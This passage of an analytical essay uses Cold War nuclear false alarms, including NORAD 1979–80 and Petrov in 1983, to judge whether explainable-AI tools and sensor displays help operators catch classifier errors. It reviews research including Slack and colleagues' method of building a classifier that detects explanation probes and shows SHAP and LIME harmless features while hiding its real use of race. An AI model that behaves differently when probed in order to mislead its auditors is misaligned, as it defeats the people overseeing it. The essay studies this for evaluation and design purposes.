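On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at SAC and in the Pentagon's command center showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the displays had the unmistakable signatures of an all-out strike on American command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. Asking whether the attack made military sense would not have exposed the error, because the data came from software designed to simulate a Soviet attack.

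Accounts differ on how the simulated data reached the live screens. In the familiar version, which the Union of Concerned Scientists still gives, a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. The Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, writes that NORAD was using the simulation to test its missile-warning computers when the data somehow passed into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors refused for lack of funds.

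The alarm ended after officers checked the sensor data behind the display. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, it lasted six minutes, until satellite data failed to confirm any incoming missiles. Briefers at NORAD later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. During the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, which left without him on board.

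Officials further from the sensors received only a number. The Archive quotes a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, in which Colonel William Odom woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling the president. Odom called back and said 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had registered no launches. Brzezinski had no way to fault either number, and by this account he believed them. He avoided waking the president because he had a habit of asking for confirmation, which would have worked the same way whatever kind of program had produced the count.

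Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and it may be about a different night. A later Archive posting, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, contains further records on an early-morning episode involving Odom, along with reports from the same period that more than a thousand missiles were on their way.

The 1979 alarm is a reason not to simply trust sensor displays. A detailed, plausible picture misled people at least as effectively as a score could have, and checking the picture for plausibility would have made it more convincing. Real sensor data was still needed to end the alarm. The false tracks had entered the system after the sensors, so officers had to check the satellites and radars without relying on the faulty display. A learned classifier would prevent that check only if its output replaced the separate sensor feeds.

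### The failed chip, June 1980

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, SAC and the Pentagon received a warning that the Soviet Union had launched two submarine-based missiles, and then 200. NORAD's computer regularly sent these centres messages giving the number of missiles launched, normally 000. The National Security Archive explains that a fault replaced some of the zeros with a 2, so the message read 002 or 200.

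No alarm in this group came closer to being a verdict with no evidence behind it. No sensor had detected anything, so there was no track or sensor reading behind the number. SAC and the Pentagon saw the false number, while the staff at NORAD, who could have recognised the error fastest, saw normal readings on their own displays. Nobody could see both. In *False Alerts*, a Department of Defense memorandum of August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that the NORAD crew on duty "had no way of inspecting the data they were transmitting" and had to assume that the other command centres were seeing what they themselves saw.

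Brown wrote that this isolation delayed the end of the alarm. He listed it as one of three causes, along with the electronic failure and the software's poor error checking, and he thought that fixing any one of them beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alarm. As a remedy, engineers were installing monitors that would sound an alarm at NORAD whenever a warning message left the building, so that officers there could examine the message and tell the other centres if it was false. This is useful evidence for the defenders of sensor displays because the person responsible for the system complained, within weeks of the event, that the experts could not see what they needed to compare.

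The military's actions in the meantime are harder to interpret. SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines, and the president's airborne command post taxied into position. The Pacific Command's own flying command post took off and stayed up for several hours, although officers had established before takeoff that the warning was false. Brown had told Carter in June that any warning, false or not, would force SAC to take precautions. SAC was following its procedures when it had the engines started, so that action does not show whether anyone there believed 200 missiles were coming.

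*False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*, published by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, says that the screens showed 2, then 0, then 200 missiles, and that this tipped off the operators. If so, they found fault with a warning that gave no reasons by watching it change, and they could do the same with a machine-learned score that jumped from 0.02 to 0.98 and back. This supports the view that opacity matters less than people think, but only for some faults. An intermittent electronic fault makes the output jump about, whereas a trained network with fixed parameters gives the same score every time it receives the same odd input, so operators would see nothing on the screen that looked broken.

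On 6 June the computers again generated almost identical false information, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon. Some SAC crews started their engines, but the airborne command post did not move, and this time officers settled the matter before it reached a threat assessment conference. They had seen the same error three days earlier, and the command centres had since set up a continuous telephone conference. Knowing how a system went wrong last time is very useful to an operator, even one who does not know why it failed.

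Nobody fully understood the June 1980 failure. Investigators blamed an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again, and in August that the physical cause of the false signals was still unknown. A Senate report, however, attributes the 6 June alarm to NORAD's own attempt to reproduce the first one. The National Security Archive suggests that later attempts may have failed. The 1979 failure had also proved hard to reproduce. Engineers had written the rules in these computers by hand, and experts had months to study them, so the difficulty of explaining the failures weakens the claim that hand-written systems are safer because people can trace what went wrong. The claim still has some force, because the investigators did narrow the 1980 fault to one type of circuit board,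 of which the computer held 552, and they could prescribe a better error check without knowing what had happened inside the chip.

### The Oko satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off at Serpukhov-15, the control centre of the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites. The system reported one American intercontinental missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty commander, had to judge whether the warning was valid. The console also graded the warning's reliability. In Chatham House's reconstruction, which relies mainly on interviews Petrov gave years later, the grade was "3", the highest.

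The reliability grade is the nearest thing in the Cold War record to a classifier's confidence score. According to Chatham House, the high grade was what first made Petrov doubt the warning. It quotes a later explanation that in such conditions "the system technically could not give the highest degree of reliability", but does not say what the conditions were. Petrov was an engineer and had been debugging the main computer for several weeks, so he may well have had firm expectations of what it could produce.

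If the account is right, an operator who knows when the machine's confidence should be low can find fault with its verdict without seeing the data. That is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that people can still question an opaque warning. But the operator's expectation seems to have come from knowing how the system worked, and in particular the technical limits that people had built into it. Someone who works with a learned classifier for years might come to know that it rarely scores above 0.7 at dawn, but an unfamiliar input could still push the score far higher. Operators who had learned this could treat an extreme score as suspicious, but a real attack might also produce one.

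The most persuasive of Petrov's other reasons was the number of missiles. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that he understood the United States would start a war only with a massive attack. Chatham House adds that the missiles seemed to come from one base. His knowledge of strategy came from outside the display, but he could apply it only because the display gave him a count and an origin. He was also lucky that the count was low. Forden and colleagues think each reported launch was a different cloud reflecting sunlight. If they are right, a cloudier day over the missile field might have produced a more believable attack.

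Petrov's distrust of the new Oko system was also reasonable. The Soviet Union had rushed it into service, and Chatham House cites historians who say that twelve of its satellites had already failed. But this was a reason to doubt every warning from Oko, including a true one, so it didn't help him tell this warning from a real one.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Forden and colleagues write that Soviet radars could give perhaps 15 minutes of warning and the satellites about 30. The radars could not have detected a real missile for roughly the first 15 minutes of its flight. Chatham House estimates the time available for checks at 8 to 15 minutes. Unless Petrov used nearly all of that time, the radars would have registered nothing whether or not the United States had attacked. He also tried to get visual confirmation, but bad weather prevented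 it, so the attempt gave him no evidence either way.

Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. People do not remember such numbers reliably, but if this one is roughly right, he could not tell from everything he knew whether the attack was more likely to be real or false. At even odds, the decision depends on which mistake would be worse, and Petrov reported a false alarm. His decision was brave and good, but it is weaker evidence that outside knowledge lets an operator tell false alarms from true ones. Petrov was also covering for a sick colleague that night, and another officer might have decided otherwise. The American nuclear expert Bruce Blair, who knew Petrov, thought he had not been conditioned to accept a computer's assessment as final.

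The accounts disagree about what Petrov did and how much depended on him. Chatham House says he told his superiors that the alarm was false, while Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. The warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, in which case he could advise on them but not hold them back. Chatham House also says that he checked other Oko satellites and found that their readings matched. That is hard to reconcile with Forden and colleagues' description of satellites that took turns watching the missile fields, with Cosmos 1382 on duty that night. If other satellites did agree, he overruled an apparent confirmation of the alarm.

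Even the explanation for the false alarm is a reconstruction. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from Cosmos 1382 to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, pointed at the sun just as the alarm went off. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. They call this a guess, but cite as support that the Soviet Union apparently began the next year to use a satellite in a different kind of orbit as a backup, so that two satellites would view the missile fields from different angles. Many later accounts don't mention that the explanation was a guess. Chatham House, for instance, attributes it to "later assessments".

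The warning was probably based on bright spots in an infrared signal. Neither account describes Petrov examining them. A display showing that the spots stayed in place for several minutes might have ended his doubts sooner, or he might have seen five convincing flares and passed the warning on.

### What each rejection rested on

The table groups the alarms by the grounds for rejecting them. For 1979 and 1980, it lists normal satellite and radar readings as evidence from another sensor. These readings could equally be called the underlying data, since a true warning would have come from the same satellites and radars.

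| Alarm | Underlying data | Another sensor | Knowledge of the equipment | Political or strategic sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | In part: the computer predicted no impact points | None in the official accounts | Staff knew that a real attack should produce impact points | Only in a popular account |
| NORAD, 1979 | None: the tracks were simulated | Main ground: satellites showed no launches | Not recorded | Not recorded |
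| NORAD, 1980 | None: a fault had produced the number | Main ground: sensors showed nothing unusual | Jumping numbers, by one account; on 6 June, experience of the same error | Not recorded |
| Oko, 1983 | No sign that Petrov examined it | Weak: radar could not yet have detected missiles | Strong: a suspiciously high grade and an untried system | Strong: five missiles from one base |

Only the 1983 alarm fits the outside-knowledge reading well, and even then the operator needed the missile count and some understanding of a system that engineers had designed. People also cite this alarm most often, which may be why the reading seems stronger than it is. The evidence from Thule falls between the two views, because its staff needed more than the alarm level but did not need the raw echoes.

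The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 can support either side, depending on whether the sensor readings count as part of the warning. A defender of sensor displays can say that officers ended both alarms by looking at sensor data. Someone who thinks the old systems were opaque can reply that the warnings themselves contained nothing to fault, and that people rejected them anyway. Both descriptions are correct, and both are reasons to keep the sensor feeds separate from the warning and available to the people who must judge it. With separate feeds available, replacing the old message with a learned score would have made little difference in either case. Neither case gives reason to trust a system in which people can see only the score.

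### Why four alarms cannot settle it

In June 1980 Brown responded to the alarms by assuring Carter that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks this was too optimistic. He argues that if one of the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, officers might have been jumpier and done something worse.

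Four successes are also very few. Officers who missed half of all serious false alarms would still catch four in a row one time in sixteen. The four cases also don't test the same thing. Suppose people reject 95 per cent of opaque false alarms on one view and 60 per cent on the other. If all four warnings were opaque, the four rejections would favour the first view by (0.95/0.6)⁴, or about 6 to 1. If only Petrov's warning was opaque, the ratio would be about 1.6 to 1, which should barely change anyone's opinion.

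These cases are also a skewed sample, famous because they were frightening and because officials or journalists made them public. The Soviet alarm stayed secret until the 1990s, and these accounts don't indicate how many others there were. Declassified papers revealed another American false alert, on 28 May 1980, only decades later. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the American alarms for the Senate, counted 147 false indications in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as a possible attack. Most of those episodes have no published account of who looked at what. The sample also couldn't include a false alarm that led to nuclear war, because probably no historians would have survived to record it.

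All four warnings were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have the same perfect record. Testing whether officers could tell true warnings from false ones also requires cases in which the machine was right. The closest substitutes for a real attack are launches that turn out to be harmless. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski about one that March. Sensors had detected launches from the Kurile Islands, which was not unusual, but the projected path of one missile fanned out over Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and officers convened a threat assessment conference. The machines had correctly detected a missile, and people had to decide what it meant. A useful history of second-guessing would include many such cases and record what each officer could see.

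The alarms also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the display. Petrov had a different sensor, government and display from the Americans, and his alarm came in a tenser year. The closest case to a controlled comparison is 3 June 1980, when SAC's officers had the false number while NORAD's had the normal sensor readings. Even then, SAC was under orders to react to any warning, and NORAD's crew did not know there was one to judge.

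## The case that explanation tools restore the operator's check

Designers of a warning system have options between raw sensor data and a bare score, so supporters of explanation tools regard opacity as a design choice. Engineers can display what a classifier responded to, or build one whose workings people can follow. Either would give an operator something to question.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran a programme on this idea from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the goal as AI systems that end users can understand and trust to the right degree. In slides for prospective contractors, DARPA listed questions that users of learned systems could not yet answer, such as why the system did not reach a different conclusion and when it fails.

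One invented case can illustrate all the tools. A satellite's infrared sensor detects a bright spot over a foreign missile field, and a learned classifier labels it "launch, 0.90". The spot is sunlight reflected from high cloud, which Forden and colleagues proposed as the cause of the 1983 alarm, and it has hardly moved in three minutes. A tool helps the operator only if its display would have looked different for a real missile. Otherwise the operator may feel better informed but is no better able to tell reflected sunlight from a missile.

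### Four ways to explain a verdict

A heat map colours an image by how strongly each pixel influenced the output score. The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is called the gradient. GradCAM, another common method, does the same for the coarser features that the network computes in its later layers, and produces a soft blob instead of a scatter of dots.

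In the sunlight case, the map would probably glow over the bright spot, so the operator could see that the network had not reacted to a faulty row of detectors or to something at the edge of the picture. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such a mistake in a network for reading chest X-rays, which had picked up on the word "portable", an indication of the type of X-ray machine. Rudin, a critic of explanation tools, thinks that even one of those would have exposed the error.

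But a heat map would also highlight the bright spot if it were a real rocket plume. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. A heat map shows which parts of an image the network relied on but not how it interpreted them, and the operator needs that second piece of information to tell sunlight from a missile.

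Feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Suppose the classifier has only two inputs, brightness and movement, and produces these scores:

| | Hardly moves | Moves like a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Dim | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The calculation starts from the average score, before the tool takes any input into account. If the tool treats all four combinations as equally common, the average is 0.54. It then adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order:

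- With brightness first, the score rises from 0.54 to 0.94, the average of the top row. Adding the lack of movement lowers it to 0.90. Brightness contributes +0.40 and movement −0.04.
- With movement first, the score falls from 0.54 to 0.46, the average of the left column. Adding brightness raises it to 0.90. Movement contributes −0.08 and brightness +0.44.

Averaging the two orders gives +0.42 for brightness and −0.06 for movement. These add up to +0.36, the difference between 0.90 and 0.54. For a real missile, which is bright and moving, the same calculation gives +0.38 for brightness and +0.06 for movement.

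This display would differ between the two cases, because the contribution of movement changes sign. It would also show the operator that the classifier gave very little weight to a spot standing still, which anyone who knows how missiles behave would find absurd. This partly restores the check from physics. The refutation itself comes from the measurement of movement, which a plain track would also have shown, but the attribution gives the operator a reason to look at that measurement.

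Ten inputs have 1,024 possible combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so practical tools estimate the shares from a sample. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) explains that the estimates from SHAP, the usual tool, still add up to the difference between the score and the average.

A third kind of tool shows similar training examples. Matt Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 briefing on the DARPA programme, describes one that Rutgers University and GE Healthcare developed for collapsed lungs. It displays a patient's scan beside other scans, which an algorithm selects to explain the classifier's decision to the doctor. In the sunlight case, the operator might see a spot recorded at dawn next to five past launches, all recorded at night, which would be a strong hint that the input is out of distribution. Some training example will always be the nearest,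 even if it barely resembles the new image, so the designer would also have to show how close the match is.

Counterfactuals describe a small change to the input that would have reversed the verdict. In Rudin's example, a loan applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. For the bright spot, the tool would show that a dimmer one would have counted as no launch. That doesn't help the operator much, since plumes and reflections can both be bright. It would be more useful to ask whether any change in movement would have reversed the verdict. The table above shows that none would, because a bright spot scores as a launch whether it moves or not. A counterfactual tool can therefore expose the classifier's mistake clearly if it lets people ask their own questions. Such tools usually look for the smallest change, which may not be the one that reveals the mistake.

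### Models built to be readable

An operator who had the four-cell table would need none of these tools, because the table shows the whole rule, including its fault. This is essentially Rudin's position. At least where the stakes are high, she wants engineers to build models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes after the fact.

One form she recommends is the points table, long familiar in medicine. A learning algorithm chooses which observations to count and how many points each is worth, and keeps the table short. An invented version for launches might look like this:

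| Observation | Points |
|---|---|
| Very bright | +2 |
| Lasts more than a minute | +1 |
| Lies over a known missile field | +1 |
| Hardly moves | −1 |

The sunlit cloud scores 3. In a published table for predicting rearrest that Rudin reproduces, a score of 1 means a 50 per cent probability and a score of 3 means 88 per cent. On that scale this model is as wrong as the opaque one, but the operator can see that no line in it concerns the sun. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so an operator who judges that the sun's position makes the infrared evidence twenty times weaker should subtract three points, which leaves 0, or 27 per cent. Rudin makes the same complaint about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and many judges may not know this, though they would if the score were transparent.

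People can also question a readable model long before any alarm. An engineer who reviewed the table in peacetime would surely ask why a missile loses only one point for standing still. When a system leaves operators only a few minutes, this earlier review may matter more than anything on the screen.

Rudin rejects the objection that readable models must be less accurate, calling this trade-off a myth. DARPA's announcement of its programme contained a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises, but Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data, and Turek's later version is labelled "notional". When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data. In predicting rearrest, a list of three rules did about as well as COMPAS,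 which has more than 130 factors. This shows that the added complexity of COMPAS did not make it more accurate, but because experts designed COMPAS by hand, it does not show that a readable model can match a good neural network.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that simple models can perform well. When data are limited, many different models fit them about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Data on nuclear attacks are extremely limited, so engineers could very likely find a readable model with no measurable loss of accuracy. But with so little data, they could not measure the more important loss, on unusual new recordings. Two models that give the same output on every past recording can still give different outputs on a new one.

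Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, where each input has a clear meaning, such as a speed or a place of origin. Tracking software produces data of this kind, so a readable model would suit the later part of the warning chain. Raw infrared images are harder because a short list of pixels explains nothing. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. For the bright spot, such a network might display "this edge resembles the edge of that plume", and an operator could see that the edge follows the cloud. But the network's measure of similarity is also learned, so the reason it rated the two edges as similar can remain unclear.

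She admits that readable models take more computation and expertise, but argues that in high-stakes work a flawed model is worse than the extra effort. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, argues that even one false positive may be too many in such decisions. This point applies better to nuclear warning than to most of her examples. She has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but her experience is in medicine, justice, energy and finance.

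### Showing evidence without a verdict

All these tools explain a verdict the machine has already reached. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks this is the wrong approach, because an explanation of a recommendation mostly gives reasons to accept it. He proposes that the machine withhold its verdict and present evidence for and against each hypothesis the user wants to consider. In his example, a skin lesion has seven possible diagnoses, and the program highlights the three likely ones. For basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's colour and bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against.

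For the bright spot, the screen might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | Very bright; over a missile field | Hardly moved in three minutes |
| Sunlight on cloud | Sun in position to reflect towards the satellite; high cloud | Brighter than most earlier reflections |
| Fire | Hardly moved | Reached full brightness within seconds |
| Sensor fault | None | Neighbouring detectors registered it too |

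In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used weights of evidence to put numbers on such a display, and tests on people gave mostly favourable results. A weight of evidence is the logarithm of the strength of evidence used in the worked example on fused scores. In base 10, the infrared detection's 200 becomes +2.3 and the missing radar detection's 0.05 becomes −1.3. The operator sees a large number for an attack and a large number against it instead of a single score. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar program for images, which converts a picture into concepts people recognise and then weighs those concepts.

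Miller intends his approach for rare, important decisions in which the user has time to explore. Decisions about nuclear warnings are rare and important, but they allow little time. He also expects the display to demand more mental effort than a recommendation. A compromise would be for the system to prepare the table automatically for a fixed list of hypotheses, so that nobody has to ask for it during the alarm.

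The list of possible causes may leave out the real one. If sunlight caused the alarm but the software drops it as too unlikely, the operator never sees the correct explanation. The 1979 alarm came from test data on the live displays, and the 1980 alarms came from a broken chip. No sensor analyst would have put either cause on a list of heat sources. A permanent row for "these data did not come from the sensors" would be easy to add, but the evidence for it would have to come from outside the classifier.

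### A second opinion that looks for a false alarm

A learned system could also be added to the existing warning system without replacing any of it. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (War on the Rocks, 2019), Sankaran proposes using an algorithm to argue that an alert is false. He fears that today's system leaves a leader, in the physicist Richard Garwin's words, "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". In the past, he writes, people avoided disaster by following a gut feeling that the warning was wrong. His algorithm would give them reasons by learning from earlier false alerts and examining a new one from several perspectives, including non-technical ones.

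For the bright spot, the second system would look for known signs of a false alarm and report that the sun, the cloud and the satellite were in line. This takes no learning, because astronomers can compute the sun's position centuries ahead. Once engineers understand the cause of a false alarm, they can usually write a rule by hand to catch it. A learned system would be useful only for causes that nobody has written a rule for, and it has the fewest examples of those. The archive may hold more than the famous cases, however, because the military presumably recorded many of the lesser false indications that Hart and Goldwater counted.

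A program built to argue one side will often find something to argue. If it objects to 90 per cent of false alarms and 30 per cent of real attacks, an objection divides the odds of an attack by three, which is helpful but far from decisive. If it objects to 90 per cent of both, an objection does not change the odds. Engineers could estimate the rate for false alarms from old alarms, but they would need simulated attacks to estimate the rate for real ones.

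The proposal has one clear advantage over an explanation tool, which explains the first system's verdict but adds no new information about the sky. A second system that uses different data can be right when the first is wrong. Sankaran does not discuss what would happen if an adversary learned which signs the algorithm detects and designed a real attack to show them.

### Whether the tools report what drove the model

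An explanation can be clear, plausible and wrong about the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what drove the output. Rudin argues that no separate explanation can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If explanations are right 90 per cent of the time, the user can't tell whether a particular one is among the 10 per cent that are wrong.

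Defenders of explanation tools can accept that an explanation leaves out much of what the network does, but deny that this matters much. A street map is useful even though it leaves out most of a city. Similarly, the operator needs only a few true statements about one verdict, such as that the lack of movement counted for little. The tools' value therefore depends on how often such statements are true, which researchers can test.

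Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for heat maps. In the first, they replaced what image-recognition networks had learned with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks to memorise them, which left the networks no better than guessing on new pictures. If a heat map depends on what a network has learned, it should change drastically in both tests.

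Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the first test their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without having learned anything. Other methods gave mixed results, which may be more worrying for an operator. Their numerical values changed almost at once, but the maps still visibly showed the outline of a bird.

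The mixed methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, or something close to it, so a dark pixel gets almost no weight in the heat map regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect especially strong in pictures that are mostly empty, such as a handwritten digit on a blank background. An infrared image of one hot spot against a cold Earth is also mostly empty, so this type of heat map would highlight the hot spot even if the network had learned nothing useful.

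The simplest reply is to use the methods that pass. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes maps that pass the first test and a further one, in which the researchers deleted the highlighted pixels from the training pictures and trained new classifiers. Accuracy fell steeply, as it should if the maps had found the pixels that mattered. A second reply is to dispute the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the evaluation does not fully support the conclusions, because the choice of pictures may explain some of the failures. That may defend the methods in general, but it helps little in missile warning, where the pictures would be of the kind that causes trouble. Passing is also only a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts it. It shows that a map depends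 on the network, but not how well the map describes the network.

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest builder can choose what an explanation will show. They studied SHAP and LIME, another popular tool, which estimates which inputs matter by adding random noise to them and measuring how the score changes. Both tools query the model with thousands of artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The researchers built a classifier with a detector that predicted whether an input was real or artificial. On real inputs, the classifier used only race (or, in one dataset, sex). On artificial inputs, it used harmless features, so the explanations showed harmless features too.

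With a single harmless input as the decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first for every case in two datasets and for 91 per cent in the third. SHAP did somewhat better, with the decoy displacing the real cause in 84 to 100 per cent of cases. When two decoys were used against SHAP, this fell to about 70 per cent. The classifier disguised to fool SHAP also agreed with the original on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases.

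The two-input table shows how an attribution can mislead. Dim objects that move like missiles may almost never occur, so it makes no practical difference whether the classifier scores them at 0.26 or 0.90. But if the score is 0.90, the average score rises to 0.70, and in the explanation of the sunlit cloud, the contribution of brightness changes from +0.42 to +0.34 and that of movement from −0.06 to −0.14. The weight of movement has more than doubled, although the classifier treats the cloud exactly as before. Training on real data puts little constraint on how a network scores inputs that never occur, so an attribution can mislead without anyone intending it to.

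Defenders can say that Slack and colleagues assume a buyer who can only send queries to the model. A military buyer could demand the code and would have a fair chance of finding a hidden detector. Better tools might also help, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one to counter this attack. But an outside adversary who can influence what a sensor receives does not need access to the code. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that imperceptible changes to a picture could give it almost any heat map.

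By 2025 neither problem had gone away, and the remedies were moving towards Rudin's approach. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show people how much each patch of a picture contributed to the result. The classifier still underwent the 2018 randomisation test, and its maps changed greatly, as they should. Building the explanation into the model removes much of the doubt about faithfulness. An operator looking at the sunlit cloud would then have an accurate account of how much each patch mattered, but would still have to work out whether a bright patch was a plume.

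### What defence bodies concluded

DARPA's programme supported three strategies: models that people can read, deep networks altered to produce explanations, and separate programs that experiment with a finished model to infer roughly how it works. Turek's briefing presents none of them as the best. Some of its clearest results concern engineers more than operators. A technique called Guided Zoom compares the evidence behind a new verdict with the evidence that mattered in training, and corrects the verdict if the two do not match. It raised accuracy in telling similar aircraft apart from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, removing about one error in nine. In another project, people with an explanation tool were better than automated systems alone at finding classifiers that somebody had sabotaged during training. The programme's user studies, with some 12,700 participants, suggested that explanations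 help most when the AI is wrong.

A check like Guided Zoom might suit early warning well. If the evidence for "launch" in the sunlit cloud did not match the evidence in recordings of real launches, the software could flag the mismatch before anyone had to interpret a heat map. But gains of a point or two on photographs of aircraft are weak evidence of how it would handle an alarm that comes once a decade.

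The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has examined the question for military AI in general. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes the demand that a system do what people expect from the demand that people be able to understand why it does so. A classifier that mistook every sunlit cloud for a missile would meet the first demand in a way, since crews would soon learn to expect the error and discount its warnings at dawn. The study proposes ways to decide what level of each a given use requires. When UNIDIR released the study, it complained in *Mystery Machines* that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce such thresholds. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still listed the "black box" nature of AI systems among the technological risks.

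In *AI, the Box, and the Black*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, military lawyers ask whether good test results could replace an explanation when nobody can explain the output of an AI used in an attack. Testing may be enough for a weapon that an army can try out thousands of times. But no test can establish how often the rarest false alarms occur, so explanation is more valuable in early warning than in most military uses.

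The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross have named explainability as a key factor in the responsible use of military AI. In a 2024 article on explainable AI in the military, Wood is more cautious. He thinks explanations are useful mainly for designing systems responsibly and finding out why one has begun to go wrong, and much less useful to the people who operate them in the field. On this view, the attribution that gave movement a weight of −0.06 is most useful to an engineer in peacetime, who has time to notice it and correct the classifier.

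Mark Bailey, an Army Reserve officer, writes in HSToday's *Why Explainable AI Is Not Enough for Homeland Security Operations* that a system can explain its high score without showing what changed, when it changed and what evidence supports the warning. He wants warnings that people can review, replay and challenge, including a record of which sources contributed to a fused picture and whether it relies on only a few of them. For the bright spot, that means keeping three minutes of infrared recording for the operator to replay.

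## Whether people catch more machine errors when they see the data

An operator who can see the sensor data can in principle catch an error that a score alone would hide. Since about 1990, experimenters have tested whether people do this by giving them an automated aid that is sometimes wrong and varying what else they can see. Most of these tests have simulated air defence, flying or process control. The results support part of the case for sensor displays, but they also show that people can look at data that contradict a machine and still not notice, a weakness that defenders of the displays seldom discuss.

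### Diagnoses and recommendations

William Crocoll and Bruce Coury ran an early experiment of this kind in 1990. Participants identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decided whether to engage them. Some had an aid that gave an aircraft's status, such as friendly or hostile, some had one that recommended what to do, and some had both. The groups performed about equally well when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance fell least among those who saw only the status.

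*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a similar result from 27 pilots who flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane call for nearly opposite corrections, so a pilot who trusts a wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the kind of icing, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, both groups performed worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

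In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 participants choose targets in a simulated command post with the help of an automated aid. When the aid was right 80 per cent of the time, its errors harmed performance more if it recommended decisions than if it only organised the information. When it was right 60 per cent of the time, its errors harmed performance in both cases. The researchers advised designers who could not guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data.

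The three experiments mainly show that a machine's errors do more harm when it also recommends an action. They are not all evidence for sensor displays, because "tailplane icing" is a diagnosis, and so is "launch, 0.91". A launch score with no recommended action would count here as status information, the kind of output that did less harm.

The pilots without an aid are a more relevant comparison. A pilot can feel how an iced aircraft behaves, which is a kind of raw data. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, point out that the pilots with aids mostly went wrong by following the advice even though it contradicted what they felt. These pilots still had this data, but they used it less well than the pilots who had no aid.

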